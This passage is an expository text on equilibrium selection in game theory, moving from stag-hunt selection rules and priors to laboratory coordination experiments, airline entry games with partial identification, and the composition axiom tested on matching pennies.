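When λ is at most 1, the equation has one solution for every h, so these hunters need no selection function, and noisy choice acts as a rationality relation that allows only one outcome. For larger λ there can be several solutions. At λ = 4 and h = 3, p can be almost 0, about 0.87 or about 0.97. McKelvey and Palfrey suggest starting at λ = 0, where each hunter tosses a coin, and following the solution continuously as λ increases. Hunting stag has an expected payoff of 2 when the partner tosses a coin, so this path leads to stag when h is below 2 and to hare when h is above 2. Laboratory experiments have since tested all these rules, often with stag hunts.

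### Why the selected equilibrium jumps

Under risk dominance, the selected equilibrium stays the same if the price falls from 3 to 2.01 but switches if it falls to 1.99. Every rule that selects a single equilibrium, not just risk dominance, has a jump like this somewhere.

When h is below 0, the only equilibrium is for both to hunt stag, and when h is above 4, the only one is for both to hunt hare. The stag equilibrium lasts until h = 4, where it meets the mixed equilibrium and both disappear. In the mixed equilibrium, the probability of a joint stag hunt is (h/4)², which falls from 1 at h = 4 to 0 at h = 0, where the mixed equilibrium meets the hare equilibrium. The equilibria thus form one connected curve that doubles back. Following it from stag to hare requires raising h to 4, lowering it to 0 and raising it again. A selection function returns only one point for each h, so it must jump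 from one part of the curve to another at some value of h.

| Selection | Both hunt stag at h = 3 | Both hunt stag at h = 1 | Effect | Where it jumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff dominance | 1 | 1 | 0 | h = 4 |
| Risk dominance | 0 | 1 | +1 | h = 2 |
| Always the mixed equilibrium | 9/16 | 1/16 | −1/2 | h = 0 and h = 4 |

The first two rows differ because the rules place the jump at different values of h. Payoff dominance gives an effect of 0 only because its jump lies outside the range from 1 to 3. The hunters still respond to price, since raising h from 3 to 4.1 would make them all switch.

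A function that returns probabilities can avoid jumping. For example, it could select "both hunt stag" with probability 1 − h/4 and "both hunt hare" otherwise, which would make the effect of the fall +1/2. But many other curves join the same endpoints, and nothing in the payoffs justifies choosing this one.

### Priors over equilibria

A probability distribution over equilibria also expresses the analyst's uncertainty. Hammond and colleagues mention that the analyst could place a prior on policies instead of reporting a set. The analyst then averages the quantity over the equilibria of each game.

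With equal weights on all three equilibria of the stag hunt, the probability that both hunt stag is (1 + 0 + 9/16)/3 = 25/48 at h = 3 and (1 + 0 + 1/16)/3 = 17/48 at h = 1, so the effect of lowering h from 3 to 1 is −1/6. Without the mixed equilibrium, the probability is 1/2 at both values of h and the effect is 0. Whether there is any effect therefore depends on whether one counts the mixed equilibrium, which many would dismiss as implausible.

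The predictions from equal weights also depend on how finely the modeller describes the actions. Suppose the hunters can look for the stag in the north wood or the south wood and catch it only if both choose the same wood. The game then has two strict stag equilibria instead of one. If the price of hares falls from 5 to 3, equal weights on the strict equilibria imply that the probability of joint stag hunting rises by 2/3, rather than by 1/2 as in the model with a single wood.

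When equilibria come in continuous families, it is unclear what equal weights would mean. Suppose someone secretly sends the worker in the hiring game to university. Let q be the probability that the firm hires a graduate. The worker's expected payoff is 5q − 3/2 in the family of equilibria where nobody normally attends, and 7/2 in the other two families. Two priors that are both in some sense uniform give different averages. Giving each family a third of the weight, with q spread evenly between 0 and 1, yields 8/3. The weight can also be spread evenly along the families by length. The first family has length 1, measured by q, and the other two have a combined length of 3/5, measured by the firm's treatment of non-graduates, which yields 31/16.

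One clear advantage of a prior over an answer set is that evidence can shift the prior's weights gradually. Suppose we give each family a prior weight of 1/3 and then learn that a randomly chosen worker attended university. This has probability 0, 1/4 and 1 in the three families, so the posterior weights are 0, 1/5 and 4/5, and the worker's expected payoff is 3.6. The answer set is {7/2, 4}, which doesn't show that 7/2 is more likely.

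Separate priors over the equilibria of the games before and after an intervention determine its average effect, because the average of a difference is the difference of the averages. They don't determine how likely each equilibrium of the second game is given the equilibrium played in the first. For example, if each strict equilibrium has a weight of one half in both games, the average effect is 0 whether the hunters never change what they do or always switch when the price changes. A policymaker who wants to know the chance of a harmful change needs a joint distribution over what people play in the two games.

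### The home insurance example

Hammond and colleagues' insurance study shows how much the pairing can matter. Two firms sell policies that cost £206 each to supply and are worth £296 to a customer. Sixty per cent of customers start with the first firm. At each firm, 72% of customers are savvy and can switch at a cost of £38, and the rest never switch. Before the ban, each firm charges its own customers £244 and new ones £206, so savvy customers are indifferent between staying and leaving. After the ban, the first firm charges everyone £288 and the second £250, so only the first firm's savvy customers are indifferent.

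Equal weights gave a fall of 14.4 points in switching, from 36% to 21.6%, while free pairing allowed anything from a fall of 72 points to a rise of 43.2. But the outcomes differ only in what customers do when they are indifferent, and a ban on price discrimination gives them no obvious reason to change that habit. If the habit stays fixed, the possibilities are fewer:

| Savvy customers who leave when indifferent | Switching before | Switching after | Effect in points |
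|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| The first firm's | 43.2% | 43.2% | 0 |
| The second firm's | 28.8% | 0% | −28.8 |
| Both firms' | 72% | 43.2% | −28.8 |

With equal weights on the rows, the average is still −14.4, but switching no longer rises in any case. Switching falls, as the regulator predicts, only if the second firm's savvy customers leave when indifferent. Otherwise it stays the same.

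Most of the listed outcomes are not equilibria. Before the ban, no outcome with switching is an equilibrium, because a firm would gain by cutting its price by £1, as calculated earlier. After the ban, neither outcome is an equilibrium. If the first firm's savvy customers leave, it earns £82 on each of the 28% who remain, or £22.96 per original customer, but it could keep all its customers and earn £81 on each by charging £287. If they stay, the second firm could attract them by charging £249, and would then earn £43 on 83.2% of the market instead of £44 on 40%.

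No other pair of whole-pound prices is an equilibrium after the ban either. If the prices are less than £38 apart, nobody switches, so the cheaper firm can raise its price by a pound without losing a customer, except when both firms charge £296, in which case the second firm gains by dropping to £257. If the prices are more than £38 apart, the more expensive firm keeps only customers who never switch. It earns at most £25.20 per original customer and could earn at least £37 by moving to within £37 of its rival. If the gap is exactly £38, one of the firms gains by changing its price by a pound. An equilibrium after the ban would need firms to randomize their prices, but Hammond and colleagues assume pure strategies. The fall of 14.4 points is therefore an average over outcomes that the model's assumptions exclude, and no choice of prior would fix this.

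### Selection rules inside causal models

Some causal frameworks make the selection rule part of the model. *Settable Systems* (White and Chalak, 2009) proposes such a framework for systems of optimizing and interacting agents. Each variable has a setting, which is a value imposed on it that other variables may respond to, and a response, which is the value it takes when it is free. The modeller also divides the variables into groups, and the members of each group respond jointly to the settings of all variables outside it.

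In the stag hunt, putting each hunter in a separate group gives the two best-response functions. For example, if Hunter 2 is set to "hare", Hunter 1's best response is hare. Putting both hunters in one group gives a joint response, which is an equilibrium. When a game has several equilibria, the modeller must select one. White and Chalak include the selection procedure among the system's "attributes", the constants that characterize the decision problem. In a coordination game where one equilibrium is better for everyone, they suggest the convention of selecting that one. They find no such convention for the battle of the sexes, since "both equilibria seem equally compelling", but note that a version with incomplete information has a unique equilibrium.

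Under this arrangement, an intervention cannot change the selection procedure, because interventions in a settable system are defined to change settings and never attributes. But if a change in the price of hares also alters what hunters expect of each other, the modeller can represent that only by replacing the system. In White and Chalak's treatment of games, the hunters' payoff functions are attributes too, so the modeller has to turn the price into a variable with settings to ask about its effects. The modeller then decides whether the selection responds to that price.

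*Equilibrium Causal Games* (Dadgostari and Nazemi, 2026) defines a game as a list of components that includes payoffs, an equilibrium concept and a selection rule. It allows interventions on a variable's mechanism, a payoff, the set of players or the selection rule. The mayor's speech could be an intervention on the selection rule. At h = 3, it might change the rule from risk dominance to payoff dominance and so move the hunters from hare to stag without changing any payoff.

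The rest of the definition largely undoes this. An intervention counts as well defined when the altered system has a unique solution for every group of mutually dependent variables. Every selection rule then returns the same solution, and Dadgostari and Nazemi call the rule "vacuous" in that case. The mayor's speech therefore has no defined effect in the stag hunt between h = 0 and h = 4, where the condition fails, and no effect at all where it holds. Their theorem on when data identify the results of an intervention also explicitly excludes selection among multiple equilibria.

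The selection rule matters in only one part of the theory. For systems with several solutions, a theorem lets the modeller declare one branch of solutions and gives a formula for how it moves as a parameter changes, provided that the solution is locally isolated. The formula applies only locally. For logit hunters with λ = 1 and h = 3, it gives a rise in p of about 0.007 when the price of a hare falls by 0.1. Extending that slope to a fall of 2 would raise p from 0.06 to about 0.20, but the true figure is 0.94. The theorem also leaves the choice of branch to the modeller. At λ = 4, each of the three solutions would qualify, and along the middle one a lower hare price makes hunters less likely to hunt stag.

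### How agents come to play an equilibrium

Naming a selection rule does not explain how anyone comes to follow it. In *Taboo “equilibrium”*, DiGiovanni makes this complaint about research on bargaining between advanced AI systems. A theorist asked why capable agents might make incompatible demands may answer "equilibrium selection", which he says "gestures at the problem" without explaining it. He proposes instead to model each agent as making a decision under uncertainty and to ask what it would believe about the others, and why.

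DiGiovanni doubts that such agents would reach an equilibrium. Each would have to predict the other's strategy accurately, and past behaviour may be a poor guide when the stakes or circumstances are new. Agents may even prefer not to learn the other's strategy. Suppose Bob can inspect Alice's bargaining program before committing to his own. If Alice expects Bob to give way after inspecting her program, she has reason to write one that demands more whenever he has inspected it. Bob may then do better by committing without inspecting it and accepting some risk of conflict. DiGiovanni also quotes the economist David Pearce, who argued that an agent can work out another's choice by imagining itself in the other's position only if there is a single rational choice, and that theorists had assumed this rather than derived it.

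Hunters in the stag hunt do not have this reason to stay ignorant. Each gains from knowing what the other will do and from being known to hunt stag, so they would happily talk. But they still face the problem of prediction. If they have only ever seen a price of 3, each must guess what the other will do at 1, and they cannot work this out from records of the old game. If one guesses that the chance of company is 0.9 and the other guesses 0.1, then at h = 1 the first hunts stag alone. No selection function can predict this outcome, because it is not an equilibrium. The tracing procedure also starts from mismatched beliefs, but it adjusts them until they match, and the hunters may not have a chance to do this before they choose.

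The objection is therefore stronger against some rules than others. Payoff dominance picks out a desirable equilibrium without explaining how the hunters would reach it, and a uniform prior doesn't model the hunters at all. Global games derive behaviour from beliefs, starting from what each hunter sees and ruling out bad choices one after another, without assuming an equilibrium. When the errors in what the hunters see are sizeable, global games also predict some failures to coordinate. If the errors are spread evenly up to 0.5 either way and a hare is worth 2.25, each hunter sees a value below 2, and so goes after the stag, a quarter of the time. Exactly one of them therefore goes after the stag on three days in eight. The models of learning and mistakes also describe a process, although their long-run prediction doesn't show how slow it can be.

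Even if a selection function only needs to predict well, as an economist could argue, it is hard to judge whether the selection will survive a policy without some idea of what produces it. Canen and Song's method infers the selection from the valleys where hares are already cheap, without explaining it, and assumes that it will survive the policy. Hunters who reason from private errors and hunters who copy yesterday's majority may both hunt hares at h = 3, and risk dominance correctly describes both. If h falls to 1, the first group can switch the next morning, while ten hunters in the second would take 24 years on average. Publicly announcing the price would disrupt the first group's reasoning but make no difference to the second group.

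## What experiments and field data show about which equilibrium is played

Hunters who reason from private errors and hunters who copy yesterday's majority can look alike until the price of hares changes. In a laboratory, an experimenter can set the payoffs, control what each player sees, and then change the price. With field data, an analyst has only records of what people did and must infer both their payoffs and how they settle on an equilibrium.

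### Large groups and the safe choice

John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil (1990) reported the best-known test of payoff dominance in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. They put 107 students into seven groups of 14 to 16. In each round, every student chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to the others. A student earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times their own effort.

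Each student earns $1.30 if everyone chooses 7 and 70 cents if everyone chooses 1. Every common effort level is a strict equilibrium, because a student who goes one level higher pays 10 cents more and gains nothing, while a student who goes one level lower saves 10 cents but loses 20. The payoff-dominant equilibrium is the one in which everyone chooses 7.

In the first round, 31% of the students chose 7 and only 2% chose 1. By the tenth round, the lowest effort had fallen to 1 in every group, and 72% of the students chose 1, the effort level in the worst of the seven equilibria.

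If everyone chooses either 7 or 1, a student who chooses 7 gets $1.30 when everybody else does too and 10 cents otherwise, while choosing 1 always pays 70 cents. So 7 is worthwhile only if there is at least an even chance that everybody else chooses it. A single partner has to be at least 50% likely to choose 7, but 14 others who choose independently each have to be about 95% likely, which is why a large group finds 7 hard to reach.

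The same experimenters had students play in fixed pairs, and most pairs reached 7. Risk dominance can't explain this, since it ranks the equilibria equally at a threshold of exactly one half. A likely reason is that a player in a fixed pair can choose 7 in one round to encourage the partner to choose it in the next, which isn't possible in a one-round game.

### Stag hunts that differ only in the cost of a mistake

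Battalio, Larry Samuelson and Van Huyck (2001) took a closer look at risk dominance in *Optimization Incentives and Coordination Failure in Laboratory Stag Hunt Games*. They used three stag hunts. Unlike in Skyrms's version, the payoff from a hare depends on what the partner does:

| Game | Both hunt stag | Stag alone | Hare while partner hunts stag | Both hunt hare | Advantage of stag if partner hunts it with probability p |
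|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large incentive | 45 | 0 | 35 | 40 | 50p − 40 |
| Medium incentive | 45 | 0 | 40 | 20 | 25p − 20 |
| Small incentive | 45 | 0 | 42 | 12 | 15p − 12 |

In all three games, stag is the better choice when p is above 0.8. The games therefore have the same best responses, the same mixed equilibrium and the same risk-dominant equilibrium, which is hare. A theory based only on best responses must predict the same behaviour in each game, and so must the theory of rare mistakes if every mistake is equally likely.

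For each game, eight groups of eight students played 75 rounds with randomly drawn partners. Behaviour differed. Where the wrong choice was expensive, the groups moved towards hare faster and more completely, while the stag survived better where the wrong choice was cheap. This counts in favour of noisy choice, in which costly errors are rarer than cheap ones. In the logit version with λ = 0.1 per point, following the solution from a coin toss gives a stag probability of about 33% in the small-incentive game and 2% in the large-incentive one. (These figures are a calculation from the payoffs, not an estimate from the students' choices.)

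Pedro Dal Bó, Guillaume Fréchette and Jeongbin Kim (2021) pooled eight earlier stag hunt experiments and added one of their own for *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*. People chose stag, the efficient action, more often when it was risk dominant. But most people chose hare in some games where stag was risk dominant, and most chose stag in some games where it was not.

The size of stag's basin of attraction was a better predictor. This basin is the range of beliefs about the partner for which stag is the best response. For the hunters, it grows from 1/4 to 3/4 of all beliefs when the price of a hare falls from 3 to 1, so the finding suggests that more pairs would hunt stag at the lower price. It does not imply that the share hunting stag equals the basin, or that there is a jump at h = 2. Most of the evidence comes from comparing groups that faced different payoffs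 from the start, so it may not apply to a group that has hunted hares for years before the price falls.

### Private errors in the laboratory

Frank Heinemann, Rosemarie Nagel and Peter Ockenfels (2004) tested global games experimentally in *The Theory of Global Games on Test*. In groups of 15, each player chose between a safe payment and an "attack", modelled on speculators selling a currency. The attack paid off only if enough other players attacked too. Its payoff varied from round to round, and a larger payoff required fewer attackers. In some sessions everyone saw the exact payoff, while in others each player saw it with a private error of up to 10 points either way.

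With private errors in players' information, the theory predicts a single threshold above which everyone attacks. With public information, it predicts many equilibria. Players used thresholds in both kinds of session, and the thresholds moved as the theory predicts when the safe payment changed. Outcomes were not noticeably harder to predict with public information, but players were somewhat readier to attack, which moved them towards the efficient equilibrium.

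In the case of the price of hares, this is partly good news, because people may respond in the direction the theory predicts even when the change is publicly announced.

In a later test, reported in *Sentiments, Strategic Uncertainty, and Information Structures in Coordination Games* (2020), Michal Szkup and Isabel Trevino found that very precise private information brought players close to the efficient equilibrium rather than the risk-dominant one the theory predicts. Szkup and Trevino suggest that players become more optimistic about each other when they are more certain of the payoffs.

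### Changing the payoffs partway through

These experiments mostly measure what people do in a given game. To learn what an intervention does, an experimenter has to change the payoffs for a group that has already been playing the game.

After ten rounds with their large groups, Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil removed the cost of effort, so that 7 was at least as good as any other choice whatever the others did. By the fifth round under these payoffs, 96% of the students chose 7. The experimenters then restored the cost. Within five rounds most students were choosing 1, even though everyone choosing 7 was again an equilibrium and paid almost twice as much as everyone choosing 1.

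Jordi Brandts and David Cooper (2006) got the opposite result with smaller groups in *A Change Would Do You Good*. Each firm had four players as employees, who each chose to work 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 hours. An employee earned 200, minus 5 for each hour worked, plus a bonus rate times the lowest number of hours anyone in the firm worked. At a bonus rate of 6, each earns 240 if all work 40 hours and 200 if nobody works. Effort still fell towards low levels in most firms during the first ten rounds.

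The experimenters then raised the bonus rate in some firms to 8, 10 or 14. Coordination improved, but the large increases worked no better than the small ones. Theories that rely on the size of the risk predict that the largest increase would help most, because an employee deciding between 40 hours and none needs a 5/6 chance that all three others will work 40 hours when the rate is 6, but only a 5/14 chance when it is 14. The change itself seems to have given the employees an occasion to try again together.

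When the experimenters later reduced the incentive, firms that had reached high effort mostly stayed there. So two firms with the same payoffs could behave quite differently, depending on their history.

In *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, Roberto Weber (2006) used groups' history to help them coordinate. Groups that began the minimum-effort game with 12 members failed to coordinate efficiently. When Weber started with a pair and added members slowly, showing each newcomer the group's record, some groups grew to 12 and kept their effort high.

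History therefore has an effect, though not a uniform one. It faded quickly in the groups of 14 to 16 and lasted in the firms of four. No simple selection rule does well throughout:

| Selection rule | Where it does well | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff dominance | Fixed pairs; groups grown slowly from a pair | Large groups that start together |
| Risk dominance | Stag hunts with a large cost of mistakes | Many other stag hunts; global games with very precise information |
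| Noisy choice | The three stag hunts with equal best responses | Bonus increases of different sizes, unless one adds history |
| "The group stays where it was" | Firms of four whose bonus fell | Large groups after the cost of effort returned |

The subjects were students playing for small sums over an hour or two, and the last row rests on few experiments. The results still show that a selection rule based only on payoffs cannot be right in general, because firms in Brandts and Cooper's experiment that had identical payoffs but different histories did not play the same equilibrium.

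### Two firms and room for one

With most field data, researchers cannot rerun the market and do not know the payoffs. Economists have studied this problem mainly with entry games, in which firms decide whether to serve a market.

Suppose two firms, A and B, each decide whether to open in a town. A firm earns 2 if it enters alone, −1 if both enter, and 0 if it stays out. In one pure equilibrium A enters and B stays out, and in the other B enters and A stays out. Exactly one firm serves the town in either equilibrium, but an analyst can't say which one.

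The claim that exactly one firm enters is true in every pure equilibrium but can fail in the mixed one. In the mixed equilibrium, each firm enters with a probability p that leaves the other indifferent between entering and staying out, so 2(1 − p) − p = 0 and p = 2/3. Both firms then enter with probability 4/9, exactly one enters with probability 4/9, and nobody serves the town with probability 1/9.

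Whether to count the mixed equilibrium is partly an empirical question. In *Learning, Information, and Sorting in Market Entry Games*, John Duffy and Ed Hopkins (2005) had groups play entry games for far longer than earlier experimenters had. Players with full information about the results sorted fairly quickly into some who always entered and some who never did. Players with minimal information began to approach an equilibrium only after nearly 100 rounds. So the pure equilibria seem to be a fair description of old markets where firms know each other, but a poor description of new markets.

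### Why records do not separate payoffs from selection

Real towns differ in ways that the firms see but the analyst doesn't. Suppose the cost of competition stays at 3 but the profit from entering alone varies. Each firm then falls into one of three types in each town. The first type would lose money even alone, so it never enters. The second would profit alone but lose money with a competitor, so it enters only if the other firm stays out. The third would profit despite competition, so it always enters. A town is contested if both firms are of the second type, and only contested towns have more than one equilibrium.

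Now suppose that the records of many towns show firm A alone in 55.6% of them, firm B alone in 30.6%, both in 11.1% and neither in 2.8%. Here are two accounts of how this came about, with the two firms' types drawn independently:

| | Account 1: equal firms | Account 2: A is stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A never enters / only if alone / always | 1/6, 1/2, 1/3 | 1/12, 5/12, 1/2 |
| Firm B never enters / only if alone / always | 1/6, 1/2, 1/3 | 1/3, 4/9, 2/9 |
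| Neither enters | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Both enter | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| A must be alone | 30.6% | 52.8% |
| B must be alone | 30.6% | 14.8% |
| Contested | 25.0% | 18.5% |
| Share of contested towns that go to A | 100% | 15% |

In account 1, A's lead comes entirely from selection, since A gets every contested town. In account 2, A leads because it is more profitable, and B gets most of the contested towns. Both accounts fit the records exactly, no matter how many towns there are.

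The difference matters when the market changes. Suppose that a licence fee, known to both firms, keeps A out of every town. Firm B then enters wherever it can make money alone. Each town now has only one equilibrium, so the analyst doesn't need a selection rule to solve the new game. Yet account 1 implies that 16.7% of towns will have no firm, and account 2 implies 33.3%. To choose between these predictions, the analyst has to know which equilibrium the firms were playing when the records were made.

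Econometricians call a model of this kind incomplete because it makes several predictions without specifying how one of them is chosen (Molinari 2020, *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*). Tamer (2003), in *Incomplete Simultaneous Discrete Response Model with Multiple Equilibria*, distinguishes incomplete models from incoherent ones, whose equations contradict each other for some values and yield no well-defined prediction.

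Older work often avoided the problem of equilibrium selection by modeling how many firms enter a market instead of which ones. If a rival's entry always lowers a firm's profit and firms play pure equilibria, every equilibrium of the two-firm game has the same number of entrants. This fails when firms differ enough. *Market Structure and Multiple Equilibria in Airline Markets* (Ciliberto and Tamer, 2009) describes a market where either one large firm or two small firms could enter in equilibrium, so even the number of entrants depends on which equilibrium is played.

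Records can sometimes separate the effect of payoffs from the effect of equilibrium selection. In towns where B's costs are so high that it never enters, A's decisions show whether A can profit alone. In towns where B is certain to enter, they show whether A can profit despite competition. Once A's payoffs are known, and B's have been found in the same way, decisions in the towns between these extremes show how equilibria are selected. This method requires an observed cost that affects only one firm and varies widely. Ciliberto and Tamer credit Tamer with sufficient conditions for finding the payoffs of a two-firm game exactly, but add that the conditions do not extend easily to larger games. Multiple equilibria therefore don't always make payoffs impossible to learn, though ordinary records are often consistent with several explanations.

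### Bounds that assume no selection rule

Ciliberto and Tamer's method allows for all of these accounts. Their selection rule is an unknown function that can differ from market to market and depend on things the analyst doesn't see. They assume only that its values are probabilities, and so lie between 0 and 1.

For the equal firms of account 1, A must be alone in 30.6% of towns and could be alone in another 25%, so the observed share of towns where A is alone must lie between 30.6% and 55.6%, whatever the selection rule. The observed share is 55.6%, so the payoffs pass, but only at the edge of the range. If it were 60%, no selection rule could reconcile it with these payoffs, and the analyst would reject them. Under account 2, the range is 52.8% to 71.3%, so the payoffs pass with more room. The analyst tests many possible payoffs this way and keeps all that pass.

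The bounds are hard to work out by hand when there are more firms, so a supplement to Ciliberto and Tamer's paper describes a simulation. For each market, the computer draws many sets of unobserved profits, and the researcher finds the equilibria for each draw. An outcome's lower bound is the share of draws in which it is the only equilibrium, and its upper bound is the share in which it is an equilibrium at all. A separate allowance for sampling error makes the final set somewhat larger.

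They applied the method to US air routes, treating each pair of airports as a market. They found that American, Delta and United affected other airlines' profits differently than Southwest or the low-cost carriers did, and that an airline with a larger presence at an airport reduced its rivals' profits more.

They then asked what would happen without the Wright Amendment, a law of 1979 that limited flights from Love Field, the more central of the two main Dallas airports. Their prediction for each airline was the largest increase in the share of Love Field markets served that any surviving combination of payoffs and equilibria allowed. The restrictions ended in 2014, which gave Canen and Song a rare chance to check. They collected data for 2015 on the same 81 markets and set the actual changes beside Ciliberto and Tamer's maximums and their own estimates, which use only data from before the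 repeal:

| Change in share of markets served, in percentage points | Ciliberto and Tamer's maximum | Canen and Song, linear estimate | Canen and Song, flexible estimate | Actual change by 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | +46.3 | −3.0 | +12.8 | −4 |
| Delta | +49.9 | −2.3 | +17.4 | +46 |
| Southwest | +47.4 | +50.8 | +45.1 | +47.1 |
| United | +14.7 | −0.9 | +4.3 | 0 |

No airline exceeded its maximum, so the data were consistent with the bounds, but this was partly because the bounds were loose. American, for example, would have stayed within its maximum whether it entered nearly half of the markets or none. The four airlines also may not all be able to reach their maximums at once, since an equilibrium that is best for one may keep another out. Delta and Southwest came close to their maximums, while American and United stayed far below theirs. Either equilibrium selection or payoffs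 that favoured Delta and Southwest could produce this pattern.

### When past behaviour is enough

Canen and Song apply the reasoning about the hundred valleys to airlines, and call it the decomposition method. Markets that the law did not restrict take the place of the valleys where hares were already cheap. Because rivals' circumstances affect whether an airline enters a market, the comparison has to account for every airline's characteristics as well as those of the route.

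The method did well for Southwest and United, but it did worse for the other two airlines than Canen and Song's summary suggests. The flexible estimate for American is about 17 points too high, more than four times its standard error of 3.6 points. Both estimates for Delta are far too low. Canen and Song point to Delta's merger with Northwest, completed in 2010, and to the data counting connecting flights as separate markets. (Delta flew from Love Field only to Atlanta, but many routes continue from there.) A change in equilibrium selection could also have contributed. One before-and-after comparison is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

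The entry game shows how much a prediction can depend on the method's main assumption, that the selection rule stays the same after the policy. In the towns of account 1, suppose that each firm had entered half of the contested towns, and that after some new policy A entered all of them. A's rate of entry would rise by 12.5 points even if the policy left every payoff unchanged, and an analyst using the old records would predict none of that rise.

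Canen and Song simulated entry decisions by two firms. When they changed the rule for selecting between equilibria from an even split to always favouring the first firm, the true entry rate could fall outside their bounds, especially when the policy was small. With larger policies, the bounds often contained the true rate again, but only because they were wider. When the selection rule changed only slightly and few markets had several equilibria, the error stayed below 3 points.

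Past play can also break the assumption, as it did for Brandts and Cooper's firms. An analyst who used firms where the bonus rate had always been low to predict effort after a cut in the rate would have expected effort to collapse, but it mostly did not. Adding past effort to the list of characteristics would correct the prediction, provided the records include some firms that coordinated well before their bonus was cut.

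### Predictions that depend less on selection

When the data are consistent with many possible payoffs, Canen and Song (2021), in *Counterfactual Analysis Under Partial Identification Using Locally Robust Refinement*, propose keeping those whose predictions change least when the equilibrium selection rule changes slightly.

In the two-firm game, this means choosing the payoffs that make contested markets rarest in the situation that the analyst wants to predict. Their measure of sensitivity there is half the square root of the contested share. For a policy that leaves the towns roughly as they are, it is 0.25 in account 1 and 0.22 in account 2, so the method would favour account 2. (Strictly, it compares payoffs with the same cost of competition and varies only the effects of firm and market characteristics.)

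The records contain no evidence that account 2 is more likely to be true. Canen and Song likewise describe their method as a way to find stable predictions, not as a summary of the data. A government might reasonably want a forecast that doesn't depend on a detail nobody understands, but the narrower range doesn't reflect greater knowledge.

The method also protects only against uncertainty about how firms will select equilibria in the future, not about how they selected them in the past. Under the licence fee that keeps A out of every town, no town is contested, so the measure is zero for both accounts and gives no basis for choosing between them. Yet one account predicts that a sixth of towns will have no firm, and the other predicts a third. Future selection doesn't affect either prediction, but they differ because we don't know how firms selected equilibria before the fee.

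Kline and Tamer (2024), in *Counterfactual Analysis in Empirical Games*, instead keep the full range. They start with all the payoffs that an earlier analysis has not ruled out. For each possibility, they alter the game, draw the unobserved profits, and record every solution. This gives a set of distributions over sets of outcomes. They then add the uncertainty from limited data. For the licence fee, the result would include both accounts' answers, 16.7% and 33.3%. The decomposition method could answer the same question only if the records included towns where such a fee already applied.

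Kline and Tamer also let the analyst change the set of firms, the available actions and the solution concept, meaning the rule for which outcomes count as solutions. They allow mixed strategies because a changed game may have no pure equilibrium. For example, three firms arranged in a circle have no pure equilibrium if each wants to enter exactly when the next one stays out. If the first enters, the third stays out, so the second enters, and the first would then want to stay out. Starting with the first firm out leads to a similar contradiction.

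The laboratory results are relevant to the choice of solution concept. Kline and Tamer suggest that Nash equilibrium may describe an old market, where firms have had time to adjust, but not the first months after a new policy. For those months, an analyst could assume only rationalizability, which rules out choices that no reasonable belief about the other players could justify. In a contested town, a firm does best to enter if it expects its rival to stay out, and to stay out if it expects its rival to enter, so both firms may enter, or neither. In account 1, the share of towns without a firm is 2.8% in every pure equilibrium, but under rationalizability it could be anything up to 27.8%.

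This method assumes that the estimated payoffs and the chosen solution concept still hold after a change, but not that the old selection rule does. Because it assumes less, it gives wider ranges. It uses the records only to estimate payoffs, so it ignores any regularity in how firms shared contested towns. Even when nothing changes, it predicts that A will enter in 41.7% to 66.7% of towns under account 1 and in 63.9% to 82.4% under account 2, although the records show A entering in 66.7%.

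## Does an intervention that changes nothing leave the answer unchanged?

Kline and Tamer's method predicts a range of entry rates for a policy that does nothing, even though the actual rate is known from the records. This cannot happen in an ordinary causal model. If a greenhouse lamp is on because the day is dull, and a gardener holds the switch on, a seedling grows exactly as much as it would have anyway.

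Causal theorists call this property composition. If setting X to x gives W the value w, then under composition, also forcing W to w leaves every other variable unchanged. Galles and Pearl (1998), in *An axiomatic characterization of causal counterfactuals*, paired composition with effectiveness, the principle that a variable forced to a value has that value. They proved that both principles hold in every model without loops, and that all other general truths about counterfactuals in such models follow from them. Halpern's axioms also include composition.

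The claim holds because forcing W to w, the value it already has, changes nothing before W in the causal order, and everything after W receives the same inputs as before. The claim applies to a single case, with its weather and vigour given. Keeping the lamp on every day is a real change, because it would have been off on sunny days.

Composition can hold even when the equations form a loop. The equations X = 1 + Y/2 and Y = X/2 have the single solution X = 4/3, Y = 2/3, and forcing X to 4/3 still gives Y = 2/3. Composition holds here because Y's equation gives only one value of Y for each value of X.

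### Fixing one player in matching pennies

To run the corresponding test on a game, we start from an equilibrium, fix one agent's decision rule at its equilibrium value, tell the other agents, and let them choose again. The stag hunt passes when we start from the equilibrium where both hunters hunt stag. If the landlord orders Hunter 2 to hunt stag, as Hunter 2 was already doing, Hunter 1's only best response is still to hunt stag. Any strict equilibrium between two agents with one decision each passes for the same reason.

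Mixed equilibria can fail. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Player 2 gets 1 if the coins differ and −1 if they match. Player 1 wants them to match, and here are two versions of player 1's payoffs:

| | Match on heads | Match on tails | Mismatch | Player 2's equilibrium probability of heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game A | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1/2 |
| Game B | 2 | 1 | −1 | 2/5 |

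Neither game has an equilibrium in which the players don't randomize, because one of them would always want to switch. In equilibrium, each player must therefore make the other indifferent between heads and tails. Player 2's payoffs are the same in both games, so player 1 shows heads with probability 1/2 in both. If player 2 shows heads with probability q, player 1 expects 2q − 1 from heads and 1 − 2q from tails in game A, which are equal at q = 1/2. In game B, player 1 expects 3q − 1 from heads and 1 − 2q from tails, which are equal at q = 2/5.

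If a machine that shows heads half the time replaces player 1, and player 2 knows this, then heads and tails both give player 2 an expected payoff of 0 in games A and B. Player 2 faces the same choice in both games, so a selection function that depends only on the remaining game must return the same probability for both. It cannot return 1/2 for one and 2/5 for the other. A prior over equilibria also fails, since it would have to put all its weight on 1/2 and all its weight on 2/5.

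The best-response relation allows player 2 any probability q from 0 to 1. In game B, the intervention therefore replaces the single answer 2/5 with an interval, and the "effect" of changing nothing could be anything from −2/5 to +3/5. Player 1's expected payoff is q/2 when player 1 shows heads half the time, so it was 1/5 before the intervention and could be anything from 0 to 1/2 after it. In game A that payoff is 0 for every q, so the intervention leaves the answer about player 1's payoff unchanged, but not the answer about player 2's behaviour.

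Player 2 had no reason of its own to choose 2/5. No other probability was part of an equilibrium because any other would have given player 1 a reason to stop mixing. The machine shows heads as often as player 1 did, but it would keep doing so whatever probability player 2 chose.

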